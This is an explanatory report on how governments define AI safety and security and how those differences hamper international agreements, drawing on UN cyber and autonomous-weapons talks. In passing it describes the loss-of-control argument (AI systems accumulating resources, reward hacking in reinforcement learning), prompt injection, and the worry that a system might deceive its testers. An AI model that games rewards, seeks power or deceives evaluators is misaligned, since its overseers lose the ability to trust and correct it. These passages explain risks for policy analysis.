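# National definitions of AI safety and their effect on international AI rules

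## What AI safety, AI security and interoperable rules mean

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems. Governments roughly agree on that definition but disagree about which harms count. One has in mind AI systems that people can no longer stop, another faulty products, and another threats to political order. Each can use its own definition in domestic policy. The differences become a problem when governments write rules together, because a promise to keep AI safe may commit each signatory only to what it already meant by the word. AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting people from hostile uses of AI. Some governments use this term in place of AI safety.

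In September 2026 the United States and China announced the same agreement in different terms. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the talks a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and refers to "AI incidents". The two passages otherwise match almost word for word. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The following Monday a Chinese foreign ministry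 spokesman still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

Super Intelligence is the Trump administration's official name for all AI. Trump says "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In an executive order of 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to adopt the new name but left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

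In the American usage, "SI" includes even a hospital's faulty diagnostic software, though a newcomer could reasonably think a channel for "SI incidents" is only for machines cleverer than people. The different names are probably harmless, since officials on both sides know which technology they are discussing. The word "incident" is a bigger problem. An AI incident is an event involving an AI system that someone must or may report, but legal definitions vary, and neither government's summary of the deal included one. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would then have to tell the other.

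### What the phrase can cover

A single chatbot sold in many countries could cause several kinds of harm. If it gives a patient false medical advice because of gaps in its training data, that is an accident, or just an unreliable product. If a criminal tricks it into writing malicious code, that is misuse. If it repeats private records from its training data, or treats one ethnic group worse than another, it harms people's rights. A hostile intelligence service could use it to break into a ministry's network, or its answers on a forbidden subject could alarm a government that regards social stability as a safety matter. Both are threats to the state, at least in the government's view. Its plausible falsehoods could also spread through an election campaign, and the automation it makes possible could widen economic inequality. These harm society, even though no individual user may have much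 to complain about.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, has no familiar counterpart among ordinary products. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument for why it might happen. As systems become more capable, they carry out longer sequences of actions towards distant goals, with no human supervising each step. Some of those goals may conflict with human interests. Money, computing power and other resources help with almost any goal, so systems with different aims may all have reason to accumulate them. Small-scale experiments in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, give the argument some support. If the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants, the system can learn to collect the reward without doing what the designer intended.

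The categories overlap. A state that spreads large numbers of AI-written lies during another country's election is misusing AI, threatening another state and harming a society. Negotiators who agree that such a campaign is dangerous may therefore still classify it differently and assign it to different ministries.

### Broad and narrow definitions

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which research belongs to the field of AI safety. They defend a broad answer, the "Safety Conception", which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers work on both biased algorithms and uncontrollable agents. They reject two narrower answers. The "Catastrophic Conception" includes only, or mainly, work on catastrophic harm from future systems. The "Engineering Conception" restricts methods instead of harms, and includes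 only research that uses the tools of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is and recommending ways to lower the total risk.

Many researchers, they argue, say they accept the broad definition but use the catastrophic one in practice. The manifest concept, in their terms, is the definition people think they are using, and the operative concept is the one they actually use to decide cases. The distinction is useful for governments too. If a ministry publishes a broad definition but pays for tests of only two or three dangers, the tests are the better guide to what it means by AI safety.

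They argue for the broad definition partly because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small dangers as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, so a definition that covers only the bomb-making instructions would divide a single problem. They also expect the catastrophic definition to shut experts on present-day harms out of political discussions, and to let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. The engineering definition would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines tend to seek power, as well as proposals to license models by the amount of computing used to train them.

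One objection to a broad definition is that it might take resources away from work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority and could still earn priority on its merits, though they suspect it would not. A reader who thinks loss of control is likely to happen soon will take that suspicion as a good reason to keep the narrow definition.

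Their argument is also harder to apply to diplomacy than to research. A funder can compare projects one at a time and pay for whichever prevents the most harm, but states that sign an agreement need to know in advance what they have agreed to prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety research assumes an outcome is harmful and can be measured. Governments often disagree about exactly that. For example, they may dispute whether a chatbot that lets citizens read about a banned political movement is a safety failure or a product working as it should.

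Even the broad definition leaves out justice for people whom AI has already harmed, efforts to build systems that help people flourish, and questions about who may legitimately hold power. A government that counts wider access to AI's benefits as part of safety therefore goes beyond this definition, unless it can describe the lack of access as a harm that AI causes.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two terms by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. If she attaches a checksum, a short value that Bob can recompute from the text, he can detect accidental errors.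 The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and recomputes the value to match. To guard against her, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key, even if the damage to the message is identical to that from an accidental error.

On this view, a self-driving car that drives well but can be hacked is safe and insecure. A medical system can be secure against theft of its records and still be unsafe because built-in biases distort its diagnoses. Safety and security also affect each other. For example, an attacker who takes over the car can crash it.

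Misuse is hard to classify under Lin and colleagues' scheme. They treat a chatbot's unintentional mistake about medicine as a safety problem, and prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model ignore its restrictions, as a security problem. They also list intentional misuse under security, but their formal definition covers only attacks on the system itself. That definition does not obviously cover someone who asks an unrestricted model for help with a weapon and gets it. The harm is deliberate, but nobody has attacked the system, which did what its makers built it to do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that others use the terms differently, and that the International AI Safety Report counts malicious use as a safety risk.

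An international agreement cannot adopt the vocabulary of both papers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety to cover both intended and unintended harm, which places most of security inside safety. Lin and colleagues treat safety and security as separate fields with separate tools. So a government that replaces "safety" with "security" in its documents may have narrowed its programme or only changed the label, and one can tell which by looking at what it tests. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security.

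### Four ways definitions differ

**Which harms count.** Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (July 2024) reported that China defined AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, while Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU all started from rights and democratic values. Those four still differed in how they defined levels of risk and what they asked of developers. Governments that fear the same harm can still set different risk thresholds, the levels of capability or danger at which a duty begins.

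**Who must be protected.** Lin and colleagues' definition of safety protects individuals, environments and institutions. Their definition of security also protects the AI system and its owner, including the model, its training data, the computers it runs on and the company's intellectual property. Stealing a copy of a model from a company's servers is a serious security failure, even though it may not hurt any member of the public. A system that picks out protesters in a crowd protects a government and endangers the protesters, so whether it counts as a safeguard or a hazard depends on whose safety the definition covers.

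**Which systems the definition covers.** Many policies concern only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can therefore be covered one year and not two years later, even if the model itself hasn't changed. These policies also leave out the specialised systems in cars and hospitals, where a good deal of ordinary harm can happen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include harms that occur during training, such as the energy it consumes and the treatment of the workers who process the data. A regulator who looks only at finished products would miss those harms.

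**What evidence proves safety.** This may cause the most practical trouble of the four. One common method is red-teaming, in which testers act as malicious users. Interpreting the result requires knowing the threat model, meaning the goals, abilities and knowledge that the testers assumed an attacker would have. A model that withstands amateurs may fail against experts within an hour, so a foreign regulator who has not seen the threat model learns almost nothing from being told that a model passed red-teaming.

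Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt that observing a system's behaviour can ever be enough to assess it, particularly if the system acts on its own and might deceive its testers. Some definitions of discrimination raise the same doubt, because they depend on how an algorithm reached its decision, and two algorithms can reach the same decision in different ways. The proposed remedy is interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a model. A government that accepts test scores and one that requires an explanation of the model's internal workings could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, even if both are worried about the same harm.

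Governments can agree on one of these points and still disagree on the others. To define "incident", for example, negotiators would have to decide whether a leak of personal data counts or only a physical injury, whether damage to a company is enough, whether a failure in an old or specialised system qualifies, and how sure a government must be that AI was the cause before it reports the incident.

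### Three levels of interoperability

Chatham House predicted that states would never fully align on one definition of AI safety, partly because their politics differ and partly because tests and standards change as the science develops. It called for harmonisation and better interoperability. Interoperable rules are different national rules that work together, so evidence or approval obtained under one country's rules can be used under another's. People use the term for arrangements of very different strength, which can be separated into three levels.

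At the level of shared vocabulary, governments use a term in the same way or at least know how their terms correspond. A common tool is a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. At the level of shared evidence, an authority in one country uses test results from another but makes its own decision. At the level of legal recognition, the authority accepts the other country's approval without making its own decision. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts another's tests or certificates as its own.

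Air travel has all three. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, defines an accident by what happened (a death or serious injury, major damage, or a missing aircraft) and when (from the moment anyone boards intending to fly until everyone has left), so investigators in different countries can count the same events. When a manufacturer wants to sell a new type of aircraft abroad, the foreign regulator can use the home regulator's findings and concentrate on the points where its own requirements differ. Article 33 of the convention obliges member states to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country where an aircraft is registered, as long as that country's requirements meet the international minimum. French officials therefore don't have to certify a Canadian airliner again before it lands in Paris. Aviation also treats deliberate attacks separately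 from accidents, covering hijacking and sabotage in Annex 17. Lin and colleagues want a similar separation for AI.

The levels require different amounts of agreement. Two governments can define "incident" identically and disagree completely about how to respond to one. Sharing evidence requires more agreement, since both governments must trust the test and know which system was tested, but they need not agree on a full list of harms. A reliable test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons is useful to a government that also worries about political stability and to one that does not. Recognition requires the most agreement. A government that accepts a foreign approval gives up its own check, so for that product it has to accept the other government's decisions about which harms to consider, whom to protect, which systems to examine and what proof to require.

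A regulator that accepts another's safety approvals has to remain satisfied with them. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the European regulator followed a day later. The American regulator, which had certified the design, grounded it on 13 March. It cleared the modified aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The European regulator carried out its own review and approved the aircraft in January 2021.

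## How different meanings of safety can block an agreement

The regulators who disagreed about the 737 MAX agreed that the question was whether the aircraft would crash again, but governments negotiating over AI often have no shared idea of what "safety" means. This can cause problems during talks, in drafting and after signing. It also affects who joins the talks and what companies do in the meantime. However, there is a good case that it mostly doesn't explain why so few binding rules exist.

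### How the damage happens

Negotiators may mean different things by "safety" without noticing. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appear near "safety" in official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. It scored pairs of terms by how much more often they appeared together in a sliding window of 15 words or fixed phrases than chance would predict. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, the term most strongly associated with *anquan* was "stability". On this reading, a European official who asks whether a model is safe wants to know if a product meets health and rights standards. An American official wants to know how likely the system is to fail, and a Chinese official wants to know how the service will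 affect public order.

Guo and Zhang's study illustrates this problem better than it measures it, partly because some of its word counts are low. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, which a single use of the word would produce if the window moves one word at a time. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded.

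For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 government and company documents in the original languages and found that both countries worry about AI and dangerous chemicals. In its model tests, the Chinese state-linked think tank CAICT put hazardous chemicals alongside gambling and pornography under "content security", a category it later renamed. Biden's order focused on how much an AI system adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. CAICT's approach leads testers to count forbidden answers, while the order's approach leads them to check whether the answers would help anybody build a weapon. A model that recites textbook chemistry could fail the first test and pass the second.

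If every party must accept every harm listed in a draft agreement, the list cannot grow as more parties join, and it will usually shrink. The table illustrates this with three imaginary states, each of which counts five harms as AI safety issues.

| Harm | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with building weapons | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | yes | yes | no |
| Injury from faulty products | yes | yes | no |
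| Discrimination | yes | no | yes |
| Leaks of personal data | yes | no | yes |
| Political unrest | no | yes | no |
| Theft of AI models | no | yes | no |
| Unequal access to AI | no | no | yes |
| Job losses | no | no | yes |

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have equally long lists of the harms they want AI safety rules to address, with nine different harms across the lists. A and B share three harms, but the only one on all three lists is AI helping people build weapons. If an agreement covers only the harms that every member lists, adding C reduces its scope from three harms to one, even though no state has changed its position.

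States can escape this by trading concessions. State A might accept a clause on access in return for State C's support on loss of control, and the treaty could cover more harms than any of them started with. But each state has to want one of the clauses enough to concede something for it. Forums that work by consensus often don't reach such a trade. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn that the UN's consensus process may reduce AI talks to the lowest common denominator. Critics have already made this complaint about the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact.

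Real lists of harms shrink similarly when only the shared items are kept. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorts the risks named in company and government policies into 45 categories. EU and Chinese rules each mention 23 of them, and Biden's order mentions 16 or 20 (the paper gives both figures). The paper counts seven categories common to all three, though its text lists ten. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test built on the same categories, also gives seven. Its shared list includes discrimination, privacy violations and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. It leaves out disruption of social order, which only China mentions, and harm to workers, which only the United States mentioned. Counting only binding duties would reduce the overlap further, since the EU's AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to just seven of the EU's 23 categories.

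Counting shared labels can also overstate agreement. Privacy is on the shared list, but it is the one risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap between American and Chinese documents.

After signing an agreement, each government judges the others by its own definitions. Two states might promise to report AI incidents when only one of them counts leaks of personal data as incidents. If the other has a leak and does not report it, it has kept its promise as it understands it, but its partner sees a cover-up.

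Even a modest rate of such misreadings can make a false alarm likely over several rounds of reporting. As an illustration, if honest conduct looks like a breach 30% of the time and the parties report in five independent rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If better definitions cut the rate of misreading to 10%, that chance falls to about 41%.

Real rounds probably wouldn't be independent. If the cause is a fixed gap between two definitions, the same dispute recurs every round until someone explains it or one side decides that the other is cheating. False accusations also make true ones harder to believe. Suppose a state cheats in 10 rounds out of 100 and its partner always notices. At the 30% rate, the 90 honest rounds produce another 27 accusations, so nearly three-quarters of all accusations are wrong. The cheating state could then dismiss a correct accusation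 as another false one. Wilkinson and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can enforce an agreement if the parties keep disputing what counts as compliance.

A forum's definition of safety determines which countries have a reason to attend. If the organisers define safety as preventing catastrophes caused by frontier models, the agenda will be about testing those models, and a country that builds none will have little to contribute or gain. India and many poorer countries are more concerned with who gets access to frontier models and on what terms, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, notes that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that mostly use it can confine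 cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers, and warns against safety requirements that get in the way of reducing poverty. An organiser who adds access and development to the agenda may keep those countries but lose the ones that came to discuss catastrophes. A conference on AI safety can also leave out the deadliest uses altogether, because some subjects have their own forum, as autonomous weapons do at the UN.

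Companies adapt to the rules they face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, among the problems that are harder to address without international coordination. Firms can also benefit from differences between rules without relocating. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek prohibited nearly all of 17 kinds of harmful content on its own platform, but the licence for its downloadable model covered only five in detail. DeepSeek and Baidu were the only companies studied whose policies covered disruption of social order, which Chinese regulation requires them to prevent.

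Two countries' definitions of safety may at first differ only in wording, but companies that have built products around the looser definition will soon lobby to keep it. A government that tightens its own definition also risks losing business to one that doesn't.

### Are the words only a pretext?

Wilkinson and colleagues explain the deadlock through political and commercial interests and weak enforcement, with almost no reference to how countries define safety. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little by restraining them through a treaty. China can't accept inspections that would let outsiders see confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Both countries hope to develop artificial general intelligence first and fear the consequences of losing. Middle powers want access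 to the technology and a share of the growth. International bodies have little power to enforce rules, and companies have commercial reasons to resist disclosure and outside checks. Wilkinson and colleagues think better-designed summits and clearer principles will not fix any of these problems.

Free-riding makes agreement even harder. Blomquist and colleagues point out that everyone benefits from AI safety, but only those who take precautions bear the costs. A state or company can therefore spend too little and rely on others, even if it understands the danger and defines it the same way they do.

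Sceptics argue that disputed words are mostly a pretext, because a government that doesn't want to be bound can always find a definition to object to, and doing so is less embarrassing than admitting that it expects to win a race. There is good evidence for some of this. France and Germany cited competitiveness when they lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, even though they were negotiating a single draft within one legal system. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that American and Chinese documents largely agree about what makes an AI system reliable or transparent, and overlap quite strongly on chemical and biological weapons. If conflicting definitions were the main obstacle, binding rules on those subjects should have been easy, but in March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues still described coordination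 as close to impossible.

Guo and Zhang reject the rivalry explanation because, they argue, it assumes that all three powers are governing the same thing. In their view, the EU is certifying a product, the United States is tuning a system and China is stabilising a piece of social infrastructure. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three use the same word for different things that have no common measure, and they think it would obstruct coordination even among governments that sincerely wanted it. The argument goes too far, because two countries can compete for the same chips, engineers and customers without agreeing on what safety means, and that competition can prevent a treaty before negotiators discuss definitions. Their argument supports only the smaller claim that goodwill alone would not be enough.

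Rivalry does not always prevent agreement either. Siddiqui and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations, although they trusted each other very little. It surely helped that they agreed on what they were trying to prevent. The GCSP article similarly observes that the major powers have begun to agree about the most catastrophic AI risks even as they fight over semiconductors and supply chains. Distrust seems to limit how much rivals will promise, but a clearly defined danger gives them a starting point for agreement.

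The two explanations also predict different outcomes when a government gets the wording it asked for. The government will raise another objection if the definition was a pretext, but the parties should reach a deal if it was the real obstacle.

Sarosh Nagar offers a third explanation in Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026). Nagar grants that interests and values matter but thinks people underrate the importance of what governments believe about the technology. Part of the problem is that some people use "AI" to mean chatbots, others systems smarter than any human, and others ordinary machine learning. Nagar cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare this to using "vehicle" for every form of transport. Nagar sees a deeper disagreement about how fast and how much AI will change things. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects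 a modest effect over decades, mostly on certain white-collar work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to transform nearly every part of the economy and society within a very short time.

Differences in vocabulary and differences in forecasts need different remedies. A treaty can deal with vocabulary by listing the systems it covers, but no clause will reconcile a minister who believes Acemoglu's forecast with one who believes Amodei's. Even if they agreed on definitions and values, they could still disagree about whether the treaty is worthwhile, because the first expects AI to raise productivity by only about half a per cent over ten years (Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, as cited by Wilkinson and colleagues). Forecasts also shape interests. A government that expects superintelligence soon has more reason to want limits on its rivals, and more to lose by accepting limits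 itself. So part of what looks like a conflict of interests may be a disagreement about the future, which events could settle.

### What vagueness buys and what it costs

Diplomats can avoid a dispute over the meaning of "safety" by leaving the word undefined. This technique, called constructive ambiguity, uses deliberately vague wording so that parties who disagree can all sign. Brookings' *When ambiguity is destructive* traces it to Henry Kissinger in the 1970s. In AI negotiations, it brings rivals into a process, spares them a fight over political values that neither will win, and leaves room for the science to change.

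Disagreement over what safety means also gives countries between the large blocs more freedom to act. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, describes how such states delay, hedge and align selectively with competing sets of rules. Because they do not commit fully to any set, they maintain relations with all sides and can help bring the rules closer together.

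Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. They had in mind two groups of researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about far more advanced systems. Both groups might support a rule on military AI, for example, for different reasons. The method suits cases where the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute won't be resolved soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a case where it has worked between states.

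Constructive ambiguity leaves the obligation vague, while Stix and Maas want to leave out the reasons and keep the obligation precise. They give a certification scheme with named safety tests as an example of a proper agreement, and a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development as an example of a bad one. They call the bad kind a worst-of-both-worlds outcome because it discourages the parties from arguing about their principles without making them do anything. This advice is useful for governments that define safety differently. They can share a test of whether an AI model helps with chemical weapons without agreeing on why its answers are dangerous, as long as they have agreed on what the test measures.

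Stix and Maas acknowledge that even a precise agreement of this kind has weaknesses. It is a stopgap, because the parties never explored their reasons and so nobody knows which new question will divide them. A change in the technology may well raise one. An early compromise can also cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy.

Deliberately vague agreements usually cause problems when it is time to enforce them. The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on Iraq's weapons on 8 November 2002. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) recounts that observers at first celebrated it as a sign of new unity. The resolution found Iraq in "material breach" of earlier demands and threatened serious consequences, but it didn't settle whether the Council had to decide again before anyone used force. By March 2003 the United States and Britain were relying on the resolution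 to justify an invasion, which France and Russia opposed even though they had also voted for the resolution. Brookings argues that constructive ambiguity prolonged the Oslo process between Israelis and Palestinians for more than twenty years and ultimately doomed it.

Cases like these don't prove that vague wording does harm. Negotiators save vague wording for the clauses they expect to be hardest, so a vague clause may fail because it was difficult. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) avoids this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a non-binding standard for national human rights institutions. A handful of practitioners wrote the text in a couple of days in 1991, and governments adopted it two years later without weakening it, so nobody had saved the vague wording for the hardest clauses.

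Linos and Pegram examined 22 safeguards in 107 countries. They wrote in a summary for the politics site Good Authority that the probability of a country adopting a safeguard rose from 55% to 74% if the Principles strongly recommended it, typically with the word "shall". For safeguards recommended weakly, with the word "may", the probability stayed the same or fell. Authoritarian governments either ignored these weaker clauses or did less than they would have done without them. In Chile, the minister who introduced the law creating the country's institution used the soft wording to defend leaving out the power to hear individual complaints. Linos and Pegram conclude that a flexible clause may be no better than no clause.

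Human rights institutions are very different from frontier AI, where a country may fear that a rival with weaker rules will overtake it. If anything, that fear should make the temptation to exploit a vague clause stronger. There is also some evidence that vague wording doesn't increase participation. *Agree to Disagree?*, a working paper on environmental treaties, links vague wording to a weaker incentive to ratify, and links ratified vague treaties to higher carbon dioxide emissions. The causation in the second link may be reversed, since countries that plan to keep polluting have reason to prefer a vague treaty.

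### When to blame the definition

Almost every failed negotiation includes an argument about words, so finding one in the record proves very little. A failure belongs to the definitions only if it meets three conditions:

1. The parties said so. At least one government objected to the meaning of a term when the talks were under way. A commentator's later diagnosis is not enough.
2. The text turned on the definition. Changing the meaning of the disputed term would have changed what somebody had to do. A quarrel over a word in a preamble rarely qualifies.
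3. No other cause suffices. With the definition settled, the deal would probably have gone through. If a party would still have refused inspections, or had already decided not to accept any limits, the definition was not what stopped it.

Resolution 1441 meets the first two conditions. Council members explained their different readings when they voted, and the legality of a war depended on which reading was right. It fails the third because the members disagreed about whether to invade Iraq. The ambiguity hid this conflict of interests for four months, and wording that plainly settled the question would have lost votes on one side or the other.

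The third condition is the hardest to check because it concerns a negotiation that never took place. The best evidence comes from cases where governments with much the same interests meet again to consider a different text. The United States and Britain, for example, declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. If they later accepted similar commitments under another name, that would suggest the wording had been the obstacle, whereas a refusal even after they got the wording they wanted would suggest another cause.

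## UN talks on information security and autonomous weapons since 1998

The UN has hosted two long disputes in which much the same governments met repeatedly to consider new wording. The first, over hostile uses of computer networks, began with a Russian proposal in 1998. The second, over weapons that choose their own targets, began in 2014. In the network dispute, a disagreement about scope delayed agreement, and governments adopted a treaty on cybercrime once negotiators had worked around it. In the weapons talks, governments agreed on a description of the weapons in September 2026, but 11 weeks later some still refused to start negotiating a treaty.

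### Information security and cybersecurity

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, sent the UN Secretary-General a draft resolution on information technology and international security. Russia wanted states to consider banning especially dangerous "information weapons". The United States led the world in the technology and had little reason to want a ban. That December the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a text that no longer mentioned a ban. The Assembly instead asked governments for their views, including on how to define the basic concepts of information security.

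In the UN talks, Western governments spoke of cybersecurity, by which they meant protecting networks and data from intrusion, theft and sabotage. Russia and China spoke of information security, which also includes protecting a society from harmful content. Hackers who shut down a country's election website breach security in both senses. If a foreign news site publishes evidence of ballot-stuffing, there is no security problem in the Western sense, because nobody has broken into anything, but in the Russian and Chinese sense the article may be an attack on political stability.

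Russia and China saw foreign influence over their citizens as a threat to the state, and much of that influence would come through an internet dominated by American companies. Western governments feared that a treaty on information security would legitimize censorship under international law.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, wrote the broad meaning of information security into a treaty that China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed in June 2009. They defined information security as a condition in which individuals, society and the state are protected from threats and other harmful effects in the "information space". Their definition of information war includes both damage to computer systems and attempts to undermine another state's political and social system or to manipulate its population psychologically on a mass scale. An information weapon is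 any technology or method for waging information war, so a news website could in principle be one. The six threats listed in the treaty include the use of a dominant position in the information space against other states and the spread of information that harms their political systems or their "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment.

The same disagreement had already been one reason the first UN expert group on the subject ended in 2005 without a report. Its members could not agree whether to discuss content as well as infrastructure. They disagreed most sharply over the claim that a state may control information from abroad as a matter of national security. In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct that would have committed states to curb information that undermines other countries' stability, but Western governments never accepted it.

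Later expert groups did better by leaving information security undefined. They wrote about how states should and should not use "information and communications technologies", or ICTs. The 2010 group recommended looking for common definitions, but the 2013 and 2015 groups reached consensus without any. The 2013 group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do online. The 2015 group added 11 voluntary norms, such as not deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure.

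The next group, with 25 members, failed in June 2017 over how international law applies. Its draft report covered self-defence, the law of war and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's wrongdoing. Part of the dispute was over what counts as an "armed attack", after which the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence. The definition could decide whether a state may respond to a hack with military force, and Cuba's expert objected to treating malicious computer operations as equivalent to an armed attack.

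Even with a better definition, though, the experts would probably not have agreed on the report. Cuba also objected to turning cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and to any text legitimising unilateral punishment by force. The American expert, Michele Markoff, accused the reluctant states of believing they could act online without limits. The dispute was about who may retaliate, so the 2017 failure does not meet the three-part test for blaming a definition.

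In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival forums, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States, and both produced consensus reports in 2021. A further working group adopted its final report in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. The report provided for a permanent UN mechanism, which Digital Watch said would hold its organisational session by March 2026. After more than 25 years of talks, governments have agreed on a fair amount, but not on whether harmful content is part of the subject.

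### A treaty that lists crimes

Criminal law needs more precision than voluntary norms, because police and courts have to know which acts to pursue. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian-sponsored proposal to write a UN treaty on criminal uses of ICTs. Russia's 2021 draft included content crimes, among them extremism and incitement to "subversive" activities. Western governments wanted the treaty to cover far fewer crimes.

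The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024, does not define cybercrime. Its title uses both vocabularies, following "cybercrime" with a long subtitle about crimes committed by means of ICT systems. States that join must outlaw 11 kinds of conduct, most of which are attacks on computers and data or familiar crimes such as fraud and money laundering. The content offences cover sexual material involving children and intimate images shared without consent, and the list does not include extremism or subversion.

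However, the rules on evidence brought back a wider meaning. A member can ask another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Each country's own law sets the sentence. If one member punishes insulting the king with up to five years in prison, its police can use the treaty to ask a foreign government for a blogger's emails. The treaty does not oblige other members to outlaw such insults, and the foreign government may refuse the request, for example because the act is not a crime under its own law or because it suspects the request is meant to punish political opinions.

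The committee that wrote the treaty could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. At the committee's last session, in August 2024, Iran asked to delete a clause under which nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. The committee rejected the request by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, and Russia voted with Iran.

This dispute comes closer to meeting the three-part test than the 2017 one did. Governments argued openly about whether content belonged in the treaty, the answer determined what their courts would have to do, and negotiators reached a deal once they took political speech off the list of acts. A glossary would not have helped, because each side understood what the other meant and disliked it. Negotiators succeeded by using a closed list of acts and a procedure for outvoting the last objectors, and by leaving the hardest cases to each government's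 right to refuse.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members agreed on a first mandate for the talks in 2013, and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then continued the talks.

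Two documents illustrate how little the governments agreed on what they were discussing. One is a position paper that China submitted to the group in April 2018. The other is Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

| Element | China's 2018 paper | US directive (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Must have the means to kill | Lethal or non-lethal |
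| Human role | No human intervention or control during the entire task | After activation, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator |
| Stopping it | Impossible once it has started | Makes no difference; the definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override |
| Choice of targets | Kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets | Not part of the definition |
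| Learning | Learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | Not part of the definition |

A weapon must have all five features to meet the Chinese definition. A drone might circle over enemy territory looking for air-defence radars, then dive and explode when it detects one, without human approval. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, hunts radars in roughly this way. If the operator could call the drone off by radio until the last moment, it would fall outside the definition.

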